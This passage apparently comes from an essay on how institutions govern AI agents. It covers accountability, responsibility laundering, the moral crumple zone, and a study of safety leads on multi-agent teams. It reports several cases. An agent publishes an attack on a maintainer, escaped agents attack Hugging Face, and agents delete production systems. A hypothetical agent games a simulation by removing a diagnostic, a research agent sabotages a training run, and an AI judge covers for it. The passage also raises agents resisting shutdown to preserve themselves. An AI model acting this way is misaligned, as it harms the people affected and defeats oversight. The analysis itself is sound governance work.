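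Dong adds a third kind, "architectural power", which belongs to whoever sets an agent's instructions, tools, memory and measures of success. At a drug company that uses one shared agent to advise which compounds to develop, the scientists might want novelty, the finance department might want to end weak projects early, and the compliance staff might want stronger evidence. Whoever writes the agent's instructions, even someone fairly junior, may largely determine which projects survive. Power does shift inside the institution, but much of it goes to people. Dong also treats current agents as a form of automation that humans design and govern, so the argument supports closer control of an agent's settings more than calling the agent an actor.

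*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the most ambitious version of the claim, arguing that certain advanced AI systems are a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. It holds that these systems function as actors, but it does not attribute personhood to them. It also argues that lawmakers who treat AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure produce contradictory rules and overlook the power that the systems exercise, for example by screening job applicants and deciding on loans. But an enterprise chose to use those systems and can stop. It can also own property and pay damages, which an AI system cannot. The thesis might suit effects that build up across millions of uses and that no single deployer controls, but it adds little to an explanation of what one hospital's agent did.

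### The case for calling agents tools

Many critics think that calling software an actor gives the people who deployed it an excuse. Adam Schiavi, a physician and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, uses the term "responsibility laundering" in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. He describes an OpenClaw agent that submitted code to Matplotlib, a programming library. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains the library, rejected the code, the agent published a post attacking him. The person responsible for the agent later told Shambaugh anonymously that it had acted on its own with little oversight. Even if that is true, somebody decided to give the agent a way to publish and not to supervise what it published.

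The objection also concerns how people investigate failures. If an incident report states that an agent acted autonomously, readers may accept that as the explanation and not ask who set its permissions. Medsker and Virmani attribute part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that runs without step-by-step direction, while philosophers use it for a being that can govern itself by moral principles. A company can switch from the first meaning to the second and make its software sound responsible for its actions.

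DeBardeleben applies similar reasoning to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI had told them to pursue advanced hacking, reduced their tendency to refuse and relied on containment that failed. The agents kept pursuing the assigned goal after they got out, so calling them "rogue" draws attention to the model and away from OpenAI's choices. In his words, "The deployer owns the deployment". Companies can also be held legally responsible without treating their agents as institutional actors, as when Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake.

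This view is right about responsibility, but people can also avoid blame by calling an agent a tool. When Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, it treated the agent as an engineer's tool and left out the people who designed an agent that would delete a production environment to fix a defect. Meta's spokesperson similarly emphasised the employee who followed the forum agent's advice.

Calling an agent an actor also need not excuse anyone from responsibility. Schiavi calls agents "public actors" but opposes granting them personhood. He wants each one to have a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorised what the agent may do and remains answerable even if it goes further. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe agents as negotiating or colluding but state that these terms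 are not meant to imply moral agency.

As defined, the category of institutional actor is mainly useful for identifying systems that need an owner, including payroll programs. For it to help explain why a system did something unexpected, the definition should probably also require that the system choose its own steps. That would exclude payroll programs and perhaps Otter, but include Kiro, which used a method no person had chosen.

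### Acting without being answerable

Software can act for an institution without being answerable to anyone, as a payroll program does. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, explains why this becomes a problem when software has more discretion. He uses the term "accountability asymmetry" for the difference between a person, who may personally suffer for misusing authority, and an AI system, whose errors have consequences only for the people and organisations around it.

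His example is an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a shared supercomputer. It could make the simulation finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or by removing the diagnostic that shows the physics has gone wrong. A scientist might be tempted to do the same but would know it could end their career, whereas the agent has no career to lose. Better training can make the shortcut less likely, and engineers can change or remove the agent afterwards, but neither gives the agent a personal reason to refuse when it chooses.

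One could reply that the deployer's liability is enough. Nobody expects an aircraft's autopilot to be accountable, because the law can hold its makers and operators responsible. DeBardeleben largely accepts this, but points out that liability affects an agent only through what the organisation does in advance. Liability may prevent the harm if the risk of paying damages leads a laboratory to require approval before anyone removes a diagnostic, but if the laboratory only buys insurance, the agent can still remove the diagnostic without approval.

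DeBardeleben acknowledges that accountability for humans is often weak and unfair, and plenty of employees take shortcuts despite the risk. The contrast between people and agents is therefore easy to overstate. He also doubts that engineers should try to remove it by giving agents an interest in their own survival. Such an agent might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off, just as some employees conceal errors to keep their jobs.

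### How far an agent resembles an employee

The universities that disagree over whether to govern agents as staff or as software can borrow parts of personnel management. Controls that restrict or record what someone does also work for agents, but those that rely on a person having something to lose mostly don't.

| Control used with staff | Does it work with an agent? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A defined role | Yes, if software enforces its limits | A written limit alone did not stop the agent at PocketOS |
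| Audits | Yes | The records can be fuller than a person's, if the agent cannot edit them |
| Separated duties | Partly | Separate accounts limit each agent, but copies may miss the same fraud |
| Dismissal | Only afterwards | Switching the agent off prevents a repeat but did not deter the act |
| Reputation | Mostly for the vendor | A good record may not apply after a change of model |
| Independent judgement | Partly | A second agent may share the first one's errors |

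In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission when experience or reputation led them to trust the tool or its vendor. This gives vendors a reason to be careful, because losing that trust can lose them customers. But past experience can be a less reliable guide to an agent than to a clerk a manager has worked with for ten years, because the vendor can replace the model behind the agent overnight.

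Shared judgement can be worse than shared mistakes. DeBardeleben cites simulations by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed. An AI judge read the record and declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection. Human colleagues can also cover for each other, but an organisation can hire people with different backgrounds, whereas two copies of a model have the same training. DeBardeleben therefore recommends that the reviewer have different information, a different task or independently developed software. He warns that models from different companies may still share many weaknesses, because the companies train them on similar material.

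### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Even when everyone agrees that people are responsible for an agent, they may struggle to identify which people. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, because so many people contribute to an organisation's actions that no individual seems responsible for the result. PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic all had a part in the deletion, and almost all could point to another party that might have prevented it.

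This is harder when agents deal with other organisations' agents. Reid and colleagues warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address. Suppose a hospital's agent asks an insurer's agent to approve a scan. The insurer's agent requests another form, which delays the approval, so the hospital's agent cancels the patient's appointment. Both agents followed their instructions, and each organisation's log looks normal.

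When an automated system fails, blame can also fall on the person closest to it, even if they had little control. The researcher M. C. Elish named this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Medsker and Virmani see the Kiro outage as an example, because the engineer could not have interrupted the deletion in time. The example fits only partly, because the engineer's permissions were too broad and someone could have corrected that beforehand, though it is not clear that this person was the engineer.

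Approval requests can put users in the same position. Among sessions flagged by its safety systems, Anthropic found that 6.3% of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is rough, because a model graded the sessions and people who use auto mode may do different work. Still, if an action in a manual session caused harm, a company could cite the user's approval, however little attention the user had paid.

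Medsker and Virmani set three conditions for real oversight. The person overseeing the agent must know why it proposes an action and whether anyone can reverse that action, have time to consider it, and be able to stop it through the system itself. The nurse who has 77 seconds for each drafted reply can stop a message but may not have enough time to judge it.

### Naming a safety lead

Assigning responsibility before anything goes wrong should help with both problems. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) tested this on teams made up entirely of agents. Each software team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model, and the researchers compared its work with that of a single agent.

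In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and a discharge cost $500, which brought the average to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost.

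The teams chose less safely than the single agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict a team's behavior from a test of one agent, or from the same team's work on another task.

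Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for people failing to act because others could. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. They often treated the problem as outside their assigned part. When the researchers controlled for these three behaviours, the single agent's average advantage over a team fell from 24 points to 4.

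Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap on this task, and neither did having the agents review each other's work. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average safety score by 26 points. The gain was 32 points when the project manager also wrote a safety document, and only this combination worked reliably across the models. The document seems to have worked differently, by making the agents more cautious without making them test more.

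The study's evidence is limited to Claude models, and another Claude model classified the agents' behaviour from their transcripts. Diffusion of responsibility explained the gap much less clearly on the recommender task. The higher safety scores also came at a higher cost, which the task's design guaranteed.

The safety lead was not accountable in the usual sense, because nobody could penalize it. It helped because it had a defined job and the power to do it, which supports the idea that roles carry over from human staff to agents. But its authority over every file conflicts with least privilege, and it could do a lot of damage if a prompt injection reached it. A company might prefer a lead that only reports problems. In the closest version the researchers tried, coders passed safety concerns to the project manager, and that did not reliably close the gap.
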